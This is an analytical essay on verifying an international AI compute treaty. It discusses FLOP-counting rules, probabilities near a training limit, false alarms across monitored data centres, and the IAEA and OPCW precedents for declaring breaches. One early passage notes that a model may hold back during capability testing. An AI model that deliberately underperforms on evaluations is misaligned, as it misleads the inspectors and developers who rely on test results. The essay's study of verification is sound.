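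The size of a training run falls somewhere in between, because it depends on counting rules. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group calculates the computation behind AI models, counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. It includes the training of any earlier model that developers built on, and records later fine-tuning separately. If a monitoring body counted the combined step as one operation, its estimate would halve, and a run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be recorded as 0.65 × 10²⁴, which is legal. Negotiators can settle such rules in advance. The EU has started to do so for developers' own reports. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an error margin of 30 per cent, according to the trade publication PPC Land. With that margin, an estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁴ could still mean anything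 between 0.91 × 10²⁴ and 1.69 × 10²⁴.

Deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability takes far more judgement. Inspectors first have to confirm that the company has given them the right model, and secure hardware may help with this. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating models is so immature that many important properties may remain impossible to assess. A model that succeeds at designing a cyberattack can do that task, but one that fails may still be capable of it, because testers may have prompted it badly or it may have held back. Testers also have to decide how much help counts as dangerous, which depends on what attackers could already do without the model.

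Rules on research have the same difficulty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, prioritized by informal assessment. Inspectors who used all of them would still need to decide whether a particular project was the kind the agreement bans.

Negotiators can avoid some of this by limiting something that inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they chose a low limit. Governments judge the danger once, when they set the number, and inspectors do not have to repeat that judgement for each model. However, a limit on FLOP will stop some harmless runs and may permit a dangerous one that is small and efficient. Baker and colleagues make the same point about test scores, arguing that even if inspectors can prove that a model stayed within a technical limit,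 somebody still has to show that the limit deals with the risk.

### An estimate slightly above the limit

Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors estimate that one run used 1.3 × 10²⁴. They put the standard deviation of their error at a factor of 1.5 on a logarithmic scale, so the true figure lies within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate about two thirds of the time.

The estimate is 1.3 times the limit. The natural logarithm of 1.3 is 0.262 and of 1.5 is 0.405, so the limit lies 0.262 ÷ 0.405, or about 0.65, standard deviations below the estimate. On a normal curve, this gives a 74 per cent chance that the run exceeded the limit. The calculation treats all run sizes as equally plausible before the measurement. If most companies aim to stay just under the limit, the real chance is lower.

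Whether 74 per cent is enough depends on the standard of proof. It meets "more likely than not" (above 50 per cent) but not a 95 per cent standard. To reach 95 per cent, the estimate would have to be about 1.95 × 10²⁴, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the limit. International investigators often work to a standard with no number, such as the "reasonable grounds" that the OPCW's investigators use.

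Both standards produce mistakes. Under "more likely than not", a legal run at 80 per cent of the limit would have a 29 per cent chance of being estimated above the limit, which would lead to a false accusation. Under the 95 per cent standard, a run at twice the limit would not lead to a finding of violation almost half the time.

An error of a factor of 1.5 may also be optimistic for a body without access to the logs. Epoch AI uses three confidence labels for its estimates, with 90 per cent ranges that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The table applies these ranges to the same run.

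| Uncertainty of the estimate | Chance that a run estimated at 1.3 × 10²⁴ passed the limit | Estimate needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 at one standard deviation | 74% | 1.95 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI's "Confident" (3 times) | 65% | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI's "Likely" (10 times) | 57% | 10 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI's "Speculative" (31 times) | 55% | 31 × 10²⁴ |

Epoch AI mostly works from public information, and considers an estimate unambiguous when it knows the type and number of chips, the time, the number format and how hard the chips were working. An operator under inspection controls most of those facts. If it withholds them, the inspectors' uncertainty grows, and under a 95 per cent standard the operator can train a larger model without a finding. Operators therefore benefit from secrecy under a demanding standard of proof unless the agreement penalises it. Baker and colleagues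 note that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a breach in itself, which inspectors could establish without estimating anything.

The example shows the danger of automatically publishing only verdicts. A body with a 95 per cent standard would publish nothing about a run that was probably illegal, while a body that used "more likely than not" would announce a breach with a one-in-four chance of being wrong. If the rule required either body to publish the estimate, the error and the method, readers would get the same information under both standards, though some newspapers would still report a 74 per cent probability as guilt.

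### Twelve alarms at 200 sites

When a body monitors many sites and breaches are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose it monitors 200 data centres, two of which are in breach, with a test that detects 90 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of compliant sites. On average, it will flag 1.8 of the two sites in breach and 9.9 of the 198 compliant ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms will be true.

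People often mistake a test's accuracy for the chance that a particular alarm is right. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a parallel case with software that detects AI-written essays. When half the essays came from AI, 95 per cent of the software's accusations were correct. Under assumptions closer to the example here, with AI essays much rarer, only about 16 per cent were correct.

A second test makes the remaining suspicions more reliable if it is independent, meaning that an honest site that failed the first is no more likely than any other honest site to fail the second. With the same error rates, the second test would confirm 1.62 guilty sites and only about 0.5 honest ones, so 77 per cent of the sites still under suspicion would be guilty. A third test would raise this to 98 per cent. But each added test also misses more guilty sites. The body would catch 81 per cent of them after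 two tests and only 73 per cent after three.

Making two tests independent is hard. An honest factory whose machines draw power in pulses, as a training run does, might set off two power meters for the same reason. If half of the honest sites that failed the first test also failed the second, only 25 per cent of the double alarms would be correct. A chip count or an interview would be a better second test than another meter, because it would probably go wrong for different reasons.

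The alarm rates in this example are not unusually bad. The site-level detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for every five minutes of data, or almost three false alarms a day at each honest site. They also tested a stricter rule that uses a whole day's data and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Across 198 honest sites, it would still produce about 72 false alarms a year.

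If the body automatically published alarms from the first test, it would name about twelve sites, ten of them innocent, and companies would soon stop taking its announcements seriously. If it waited for the second test, it would name about two, each with nearly a one-in-four chance of being innocent. Automatic publication makes more sense once inspectors have visited. The body could still publish the number of alarms without naming the sites, so that outsiders could check how often its tests go wrong.

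A 15 per cent chance may still be a good reason to investigate. Baker and colleagues list steps for handling ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification through closer inspection to a temporary shutdown of the suspect's chips. Because a mistaken request takes an honest company an afternoon to answer and a mistaken shutdown could cost it millions of dollars, the body could set a low standard of proof for the request and a high one for the shutdown.

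### Can experts leave the cost of error to others?

Basing a standard of proof on how bad a mistake would be looks like a political act, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s over whether scientists can avoid it. In his 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner argued that they can't. He reasoned that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

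His argument implies that the statement "the run exceeded the limit" is partly a moral one. A figure of 74 per cent might be plenty if a missed breach could lead to a catastrophe, but far too little if a false accusation could lead to sanctions between nuclear powers. An inspector who signs the statement has weighed those risks, even if he thinks he only did a calculation.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He added that people use the same hypothesis for many decisions with different stakes, so no single level of certainty could suit all of them. For the data centre, the same 74 per cent might justify an inspection and a diplomatic note but not an embargo. A verdict of "breach" or "no breach" would leave out the probability that governments need to choose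 between these responses.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 74 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 74 per cent. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. The practical version of Rudner's point, that the reported probability can depend on choices its readers never see, is easier to test. If the inspectors had put their error at a factor of 2 instead of 1.5, they would have reported 65 per cent, and the verdict would have been the same under both standards. If they had counted a multiplication and addition as one operation, they would have reported about 14 per cent, and the verdict under "more likely than not" would have changed.

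Later philosophers extended both sides of the debate. Isaac Levi separated deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and held that only the second requires weighing practical costs. Heather Douglas argued from about 2000 that the costs of error matter well before the final verdict, for example when researchers classify ambiguous samples. Inspectors in an AI investigation might face a similar choice when deciding whether an unclear log records training or fine-tuning. Gregor Betz defended the older ideal of value-free science in 2013, suggesting that scientists can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. An inspector might, for example, report that "the run used between 0.67 and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with 90 per cent confidence".

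Jeffrey's approach works for a limit on computation if governments write the counting rules and a standard of proof for each consequence into the treaty before anyone knows which state will be accused. Rudner was right that someone has to decide how much certainty is enough, but governments could make that decision instead of the inspectors. The inspectors would then report a probability, and everyone could check it against the treaty.

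The approach is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. Experts have no agreed method for turning test results into a probability that a model would help someone build a weapon, so a published figure of 74 per cent would mostly reflect which tests they chose and how they read the results. Douglas's argument fully applies here. The monitoring body would do better to publish the tests, the results and each expert's reasoning, including any disagreement.

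## Who declares a breach: inspectors and governors at the IAEA

An inspector who reports a 74 per cent chance that a training run exceeded the limit has not yet accused any state of breaking its promises. The IAEA has made such accusations more often than any other inspectorate. By 2015 its secretariat had reported eight states to the Board of Governors for violating their safeguards agreements, and the Board had declared six of them in non-compliance. In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, Findlay (2015) reckons that the agency has more experience with non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined.

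### One paragraph of the Statute

Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute of 1957, sets out the process. Inspectors determine whether a state is keeping to its agreement with the agency. If it is not, they "shall report" this to the director-general, who must pass their report on to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred". It also reports the non-compliance to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, but the article sets no deadline for this report.

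An AI agreement could copy this article. If inspectors then concluded from a data centre's logs that the host state had broken the agreement, the head of the monitoring body would have to pass their conclusion to the council. The council would decide whether it agreed. If it did, it would have to send the case to the Security Council, even if that was inconvenient.

The article leaves it unclear who decides that a breach has occurred. The inspectors "determine" compliance but the Board "finds" non-compliance, so a governor could treat the inspectors' report as a verdict to pass on or as evidence for his own verdict. In *Defining Noncompliance*, John Carlson, who headed Australia's nuclear safeguards office, reads the article as a two-step process. The inspectors decide whether the facts justify a report of non-compliance, which the director-general must forward even if he disagrees with it.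 The Board then decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance.

Later agreements made the process less clear. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The agreements they sign with the IAEA follow a 1972 model that does not contain the word "non-compliance". Under paragraph 19 of the model, if the Board finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons, it "may" make the reports described in Article XII.C.

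The IAEA Statute uses "shall" where the model safeguards agreement uses "may". Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, takes this to mean that the Board can choose whether to report a case (*IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards*, UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2020). Carlson disagrees in *IAEA safeguards* (2022). He concludes from a history of the negotiations compiled by American participants that the drafters chose "may" so that the Board could act on strong suspicion when it could not prove non-compliance. In his view, they did not mean to let the Board find a breach and then keep it from the Security Council.

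Member states have also never agreed on what non-compliance is. The agency's Safeguards Glossary, which has no legal force, defines it as a state's violation of its safeguards agreement, a definition Findlay calls circular. Read literally, it would cover a late form as well as a hidden reactor. Carlson argues that the Statute cannot mean this, because safeguards cases would then fill the agendas of the Board and the Security Council. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, describes the opposite error of treating a finding of non-compliance as proof of a secret weapons programme, although a state can break its safeguards agreement without having one.

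### Before a case reaches the Board

The Statute seems to assume that an inspector would raise the alarm and everything else would follow from it. Today inspectors work with analysts who study satellite images, scientific papers and intelligence from member states. They all report to a deputy director-general for safeguards, a post the Statute does not mention. The deputy decides whether a suspicion is credible enough to take to the director-general, who decides whether to settle it with the state or inform the Board.

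These early decisions call for judgement. When inspectors first checked North Korea's declaration in the early 1990s, the nuclear material they found differed from the declared amount by 60 grams. The agency normally counts a difference as a discrepancy only above 100 grams. Heinonen, then an inspector, wanted to report it anyway, because North Korea had not been forthcoming and he suspected it had more undeclared material. The staff argued about it at length before they told the director-general. If they had applied the 100-gram rule mechanically, they might have missed the start of the agency's most serious case.

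A director-general can also put pressure on a state by threatening to report it to the Board. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at an Egyptian research site, and an agency official mentioned them in a speech. Egypt's ambassador wrote a letter accusing the agency of incompetence or "ill intent". Mohamed ElBaradei, then director-general, told him to withdraw it or the Board would receive a detailed account of the incompetence the agency had dealt with in Egypt. Findlay relays ElBaradei's own account that a conciliatory letter arrived within days.

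### Dropping the word in 2003

In the first three cases, Iraq, Romania and North Korea, the director-general used the word "non-compliance" and the Board followed him. Laura Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer, told Findlay that this caused no trouble because members generally accepted that a breach had occurred and that the Security Council should know about it. Members had no such general agreement about Iran.

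In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. Inspectors visited in February 2003, and Iran admitted that one was a plant for enriching uranium, a process that makes uranium usable in reactors or, taken further, in bombs. The United States pressed ElBaradei to write "non-compliance" in his reports, because under the Statute the word seemed to oblige the Board to report Iran to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet.

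ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers whether he had to use the word "non-compliance". After studying the Statute, the safeguards agreements and the earlier cases, they advised that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance and what to call it. They also concluded that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. His report of 10 November 2003 therefore described Iran's concealment and the resulting "breaches of its obligation to comply". The Board repeated his language and made no finding. The secretariat did not use "non-compliance" again about Iran, or about Libya, South Korea, Egypt or Syria, according to *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016).

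The change left the declaration to the Board but did not keep the secretariat out of politics. ElBaradei later wrote that he avoided the word "non-compliance" "so as not to prejudice the Board". People sympathetic to him said he also wanted more time for diplomacy and feared that the Security Council, the United States or Israel would act too soon. Iraq had just been invaded despite the inspectors' efforts. He also worried that Iran would leave the NPT, as North Korea had. Peter Jenkins, Britain's governor on the Board, recalled that before the vote on Iran in 2005 ElBaradei "made no secret" of his wish to save member states from a step he opposed.

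Australia complained that by avoiding the word "non-compliance" the secretariat had let politics into a technical recommendation. Findlay replies that using it would have looked just as political, since governments were fighting over it. Both are probably right. Because the word could send a country to the Security Council, ElBaradei had no wording that everyone would see as neutral. A rule adopted years earlier that always left the word to the Board would have spared him the choice.

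Iran also used the word's absence to argue that the Board's 2006 report to the Security Council had no legal basis, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any "non-compliance". Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department when the Iranian case began, rejects this argument in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). He points out that the Board had already reported Libya on the basis of a document that mentioned only a "breach", and he blames the agency for never officially rebutting Iran.

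The agency remained cautious about its wording. At a private briefing in February 2010, governors asked whether Syria had violated its agreement by refusing an inspection of a declared reactor. The agency's legal adviser answered that a flat refusal would "not be consistent with safeguards obligations", and quickly added that talks on a new date were under way. According to a leaked American cable, diplomats in the room heard him begin to say "violation" and stop. Heinonen, by then head of safeguards, said privately that he would have called it non-compliance.

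### Six findings and two exceptions

The table sets out the eight cases up to 2011, based on the accounts by Findlay, UNIDIR and Goldschmidt.

| State and year of the Board's decision | What the secretariat reported | Director-general's term | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Undeclared nuclear work, discovered after the Gulf War | Non-compliance | Found non-compliance and reported it |
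| Romania, 1992 | A laboratory experiment in 1985 | Non-compliance | Chair noted non-compliance; Security Council told for information only |
| North Korea, 1993 | Inconsistent plutonium figures and a refused inspection | Non-compliance | Found non-compliance and reported it |
| Libya, 2004 | A secret enrichment programme and weapon designs | Breach | Found non-compliance; Security Council told for information only |
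| South Korea, 2004 | Enrichment and plutonium experiments | Failures to report | No finding and no report |
| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared uranium, thorium and experiments | Failures to report | No finding and no report |
| Iran, 2005 | A concealed enrichment programme | Breaches | Found non-compliance; reported it in 2006 |
| Syria, 2011 | A building that was "very likely" a reactor | No equivalent term | Found non-compliance and reported it |

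South Korea disclosed its own violations in August 2004, when it told the agency that scientists at its atomic energy institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Inspectors then learned of undeclared uranium conversion in the 1980s and of an experiment in separating plutonium, the other material used in bombs. South Korea maintained that its government had not known. ElBaradei called the violations a matter of "serious concern", and the Board's chair repeated the phrase in a summary of the discussion. She added that the quantities were not significant, that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated.

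Governments had other reasons to be lenient. South Korea was taking part in the six-nation talks on North Korea's weapons, and it lobbied in Washington against a report that would put it in the same class as North Korea and Iran. American officials were divided, but their ambassador told the Board that the violation did not merit a report to the Security Council. Goldschmidt thinks political considerations dominated and has no doubt that South Korea was in non-compliance. He notes, as Findlay records, that the country had refused the agency's requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003.

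Safeguards staff noticed that Egyptian scientists had published work that did not match their government's declarations. Egypt had failed to report 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and some fuel rods, along with experiments that went on until 2003. ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, called the "repeated failures" a matter of concern, but the Board again passed no resolution.

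The Board did not fully explain its decision. Goldschmidt infers that members were influenced by the small quantities, the age of some of the work, which went back decades, and the fact that Egyptian scientists had published part of it, and that they did not want to treat Egypt like Iran when they had just let South Korea off. He finds none of these reasons satisfactory. If publication were an excuse, a state could publish something about its secret experiments and then call its failure to declare them an oversight. The Board had also not excused Iran, even though Iran had tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with only 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas.

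South Korea's treatment looks odd next to Romania's. Both states disclosed laboratory-scale work, cooperated fully and later received a clean assessment from the agency. Yet in 1992 the director-general called Romania's experiment non-compliance and the Board informed the Security Council. Romania's new government could blame the regime it had replaced, so the finding did it little harm. By 2004 the dispute over Iran had made a finding of non-compliance far more damaging.

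Carlson explains the Board's decisions with the principle that a breach becomes non-compliance when it has actual or potential significance for building weapons. He compared seven cases on five factors. In his table, all five states that the Board had found in non-compliance intended to scale up their production of bomb material, and all had nuclear programmes with actual or planned elements that might serve weapons. South Korea and Egypt had neither. The table separates the two groups cleanly, but Carlson drew it up after the decisions, and a state's intentions are the hardest thing to establish. He also recorded no obstruction by South Korea, although it had refused those visits.

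A state's cooperation after discovery explains whether the Board asked the Security Council to act. Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria resisted the inspectors, and the Board reported all four to the Council for action. Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt cooperated, and the Board reported them for information only or not at all. Libya is the most telling case because it had sought nuclear weapons for years, yet the Board commended its efforts to put things right. But cooperation is hard to separate from political alignment. The four states that resisted were also on bad terms with the United States, and Libya had made a deal with Washington and London before the agency knew about it.

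Politics affected the timing at least as much as the verdict. Carlson thinks Iran was clearly in non-compliance in 2003, but the Board did not make that finding until almost two years after ElBaradei's November report. Twice in that time, the Board held back after Iran promised the Europeans that it would suspend enrichment. In August 2005 Iran restarted uranium conversion, a step before enrichment. The next month the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. ElBaradei's report for that meeting contained no decisive new evidence, and Findlay judges that the Europeans had simply lost patience.

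China and Russia opposed sending the case to the Security Council, so the Europeans removed the referral from the resolution. This let the Board declare a breach without immediately referring Iran to the Council. The Board reported Iran the following February, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions.

In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance for building a reactor without declaring it, although inspectors had reported only that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Israel had bombed it in 2007, Syria had cleared the rubble, and inspectors got one visit to the site. The new director-general, Yukiya Amano, reported their conclusion in May 2011. Only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted for the finding, with 6 against, 11 abstaining and one absent. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, would have demanded a special inspection first, because a Syrian refusal would have made the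 case stronger. The Board had demanded one from North Korea in 1993, and when North Korea refused, governors could find a breach without settling how much plutonium it had made.

Russia explained its vote by arguing that the site no longer existed and so threatened nobody, which is an objection to the response and not to the inspectors' findings. UNIDIR goes further and says that no member state openly challenged the secretariat's technical findings in any of the eight cases. This is too strong if it includes the accused states, since Syria blamed Israeli bombs for the uranium particles at the site and Iran published a rebuttal of a report in 2004. It is a fair description of the states judging them, which mostly argued about how to classify the facts and how to respond.

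### The finding against Iran in June 2025

The Board made its next finding fourteen years later, again about Iran. On 31 May 2025 the director-general, Rafael Grossi, sent governors an assessment they had requested the previous November. He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. He also reported that the agency had no credible indications that such a programme was continuing.

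On 12 June the Board resolved that Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material constituted non-compliance. Of the 35 members, 19 voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. As in 2005, the Board put off its report to the Security Council.

Much of Iran's undeclared work was more than twenty years old, and age had counted as an excuse for Egypt. Iran's case differed because it had spent six years giving explanations that the agency did not find credible. The resolution treated that lack of cooperation as the breach, so governors did not have to decide whether Iran was building a bomb. Alvira stresses that the finding did not confirm a clandestine weapons programme, a distinction that mattered because Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the resolution.

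Iran accused Grossi of bias. In July, after the attacks, it suspended cooperation with the agency by law, although the finding had called for more cooperation. The disputed snapback of UN sanctions followed in September. In November 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its enriched uranium and give inspectors access.

These votes were close enough that the voting rule determined the outcome. The Board needs only a simple majority of those voting. Under the OPCW's rule, which requires two thirds of all members, a finding would have needed 24 votes, and those against Iran in 2005 and 2025 and against Syria in 2011 would all have failed. A rule requiring a majority of all members, which is 18, would have stopped only the Syrian finding. At least 11 governors abstained in each of the three votes, and some of them might have voted differently under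 a stricter rule.

Findlay notes that support for findings of noncompliance fell with each vote from 1991 to 2011. He attributes this largely to a split between Western and non-aligned states, but also to more ambiguous evidence. The 2025 finding received 19 votes, slightly more than the 17 for the finding against Syria, but still far from the near-consensus of the early cases.

### Should inspectors make the accusation?

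Goldschmidt wants the Board to decide that any special report on a single state counts as a report of non-compliance unless the director-general says otherwise in it. The Board could still decline to make a formal finding if it thought the circumstances did not warrant one, but members could no longer pretend that nobody had reported a breach. He also wants the Board to go back and declare South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance, and to report this to the Security Council for information only.

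Goldschmidt cites Libya as evidence that this need not hurt a state that cooperates. After the Board's finding in 2004, the United States lifted sanctions, France discussed nuclear cooperation, and in 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council. He thinks the secretariat would not dare to hide breaches in its annual report to avoid the label, because it would lose its credibility if the cover-up came to light.

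Under Goldschmidt's rule, though, the director-general would still decide whether to write "this is not a report of non-compliance", and governments would fight over that sentence as they fought over the word "non-compliance" in 2003. He has also proposed a standing Security Council resolution under which findings would have more serious consequences for states that do not cooperate. That would give those states and their friends more reason to fight the findings.

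Carlson calls Goldschmidt's approach rigid, but he also thinks inspectors should make clear in their report whether they consider the facts to be non-compliance. He would have them report serious breaches even when they are undecided on that question. The Board would then exercise its own judgement, which he insists is not the same as playing politics. Governors who disagreed with the inspectors would have to do so knowingly.

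Findlay supports the practice since 2003 of keeping the word "non-compliance" out of inspectors' reports, because it confirms that the Board "must take responsibility for declaring a state to be in non-compliance". He thinks the secretariat should provide data and analysis and point out breaches, but governors should decide whether to declare non-compliance. He also argues that nobody can make the process "machine-like and automatic", because every case so far has been different and the agency needs room for solutions its founders did not foresee.

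Findlay expects the system to function well as long as the secretariat reports accurately, and the delay over Iran is the best test of that view. In November 2003 the secretariat gave the Board a detailed account of Iran's concealment, but the Board waited 22 months before finding Iran in non-compliance. The delay had some benefit, because Iran suspended parts of its enrichment work for some of that time. But Iran also learned that promises made just before a Board meeting could postpone a finding.

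### Would a definition help?

Carlson proposes written guidelines to prevent inconsistent verdicts. The Board would ask whether the undeclared work involved bomb material, whether the breaches formed a pattern, whether the state had obstructed inspectors, and how it had behaved in the past. He would set the standard of proof at the balance of probabilities, since a state close to exposure will deny access long before inspectors find a weapon. Once inspectors had found undeclared material, the state would have to show that the material had a peaceful purpose. By 2022 he had refined the test, defining non-compliance as a "material breach", one that violates a provision essential to the agreement's purpose.

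Findlay doubts that any wording would settle the marginal cases, where the evidence is suspicious but not damning. Agreeing on guidelines also seems difficult. Australia proposed them in 2004, the Board had not adopted any by 2009, and in 2022 Carlson was still asking for a common understanding of the term. Findlay explains that governments are reluctant because they know a precise rule might one day apply to them.

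Guidelines would have required the Board to explain why South Korea's secret uranium enrichment was less serious than Romania's single experiment, though they would not have removed the pressure to protect South Korea. Carlson's answer might have persuaded people. Instead, the Board's chair listed mitigating facts without tying them to any test, so Iran could later cite the two cases as proof of double standards.

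A breach is easier to define for a limit on training runs than it was for nuclear safeguards. Negotiators could agree that a state is in breach if an operator on its territory trains a model above 10²⁴ FLOP without registering it, and that smaller reporting errors only need to be corrected. They would still have to decide whether a state is in breach if its government did not know about the training run. Any state whose private companies own the data centres would have an obvious defence, the one South Korea used when it said its scientists had acted without permission.

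### Keeping the declaration apart from the referral

The nuclear cases support leaving the declaration to governments, because the Board's vote has filtered the experts' reports without adding accusations of its own. In all six findings up to 2011, and again in 2025, the Board acted only after the secretariat had reported undeclared work or a refusal to cooperate. Its doubtful decisions have been to delay a finding or not make one. This should reassure governments that worry about officials in a monitoring body setting off a crisis, but not victims of a breach. Voting has not made the verdicts more accurate or more even-handed, though that is the usual argument for it.

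A council can declare a breach even when inspectors have not used the word, as the Board did for Libya, Iran and Syria. An AI agreement could therefore forbid inspectors to use it but require them to report everything else, including which provision the facts bear on and how probable a violation is. The head of the body would then not have to decide whether to use the word, so nobody could infer his politics from that decision.

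Paragraph 19 of the nuclear model offers a way to treat obstruction as a breach in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest. If the operator of the 50,000-chip data centre had deleted its logs, the council would only have to give the host state a fair chance to explain and then find that the inspectors could not verify that the run had stayed within the limit.

The feature of the IAEA Statute that is hardest to defend is the requirement that the Board report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. Governors who feared the referral avoided the finding, and the Board made progress on Iran only when it separated the two. An AI council could vote on whether there was a breach within, say, 60 days of the inspectors' report, and decide later how to respond. A member that wanted to protect an ally could still vote no, but it could not keep the question off the agenda for 22 months while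 training continued at the data centre.

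## Naming who is responsible: the OPCW's attribution team

IAEA governors rarely have to ask who was responsible for a breach, because undeclared nuclear material usually turns up in a government-run laboratory. After a chemical attack in a civil war, investigators may have only victims, residue and a burst gas cylinder, and any of several armed forces might have carried out the attack. In Syria, three bodies investigated such attacks one after another, each with different powers.

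### From fact-finding to blame

In April 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks on Syrian towns, the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, set up a Fact-Finding Mission. He relied on his general authority to uphold the Convention's purpose, and the Executive Council and the Security Council later reinforced that authority (OPCW, 2019). Syria agreed to receive the mission, so no state had to make a formal accusation. The mission could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who. By June 2019 it had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in at least 39 incidents (OPCW, *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team*, 2019).

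In August 2015 the Security Council created a second body, the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to name those responsible in cases the mission had confirmed. The vote was unanimous, so Russia supported attribution by experts at that point. The Mechanism attributed six attacks. It blamed Syrian forces for three in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two with mustard agent, a blistering chemical. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, the Mechanism corrected some of the mission's findings but confirmed most.

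The Mechanism's mandate was due to expire, and Russia vetoed an extension on 24 October 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out. It vetoed two more attempts to extend it in November. Russia complained, among other things, that the investigators had not visited the town. The Mechanism closed, as the North Korea panel would in 2024.

### The vote of June 2018

Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. Eleven states asked for a special session of the Conference, the meeting of all the parties, and more than 64 countries supported the request (Sanders-Zakre, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, 2018). The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that 152 parties attended. Opponents forced a vote on the agenda and lost it 98 to 9. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and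 none won more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi then withdrew.

The British proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, more than the 71 needed for two thirds of the votes cast. Another 46 of the states attending voted neither way, and the 82 in favour made up only about 42 per cent of the OPCW's membership. Russia, China, Iran and Syria voted against, but so did India, South Africa, the Philippines, Botswana and Namibia. India had told the session that it wanted to strengthen the Convention, according to the Indian Embassy in the Netherlands' *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (2018).

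Russia compared the OPCW to a sinking ship after the vote (Newstalk, *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship*, 2018). In November a Russian-backed attempt to curb the new powers failed by 82 votes to 30. Russia and its allies also challenged the 2019 budget, which included money for the new work. This forced the first budget vote in the organisation's history (The Moscow Times, 2018), and the Conference adopted the budget.

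The OPCW's June 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, orders the secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The order covers attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has found to be certain or likely and that the Mechanism had not reported on. It has no end date. Elsewhere, the director-general may help identify perpetrators only if a state investigating an attack on its own territory asks him to.

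### How the team reaches a name

The secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019 with about ten members. It works under the director-general and may not seek instructions from any government. Its first staff and supporting experts came from 13 countries, including Kenya, South Korea, Serbia, Brazil and Canada, and none came from a permanent member of the Security Council.

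The team chooses its own cases. In 2019, it could investigate 33 of the 39 confirmed incidents, and it picked nine based on casualties, the available evidence and the type of chemical. This choice gives the experts some power, because a team that wanted to spare one side could choose the other side's attacks. The published criteria make such bias harder to hide. The team also can't open a case until the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed the attack. The mission reported on a 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita only in January 2022, and the team started investigating it in March 2024.

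The team cannot compel anyone to give evidence. Syria refused to issue visas or provide documents, according to Arab News' *New chemical weapons team to launch first Syria investigations*. Investigators therefore worked from the mission's samples, interviews, satellite images, videos and information that governments and private groups chose to share. Some of those groups had a stake in the outcome. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, which has long documented the Assad government's abuses, describes itself in SNHR (2026) as a primary source for all the team's reports. The team tries to correct for this by requiring corroboration from separate sources, checking the time and location of each video, and hiring outside specialists.

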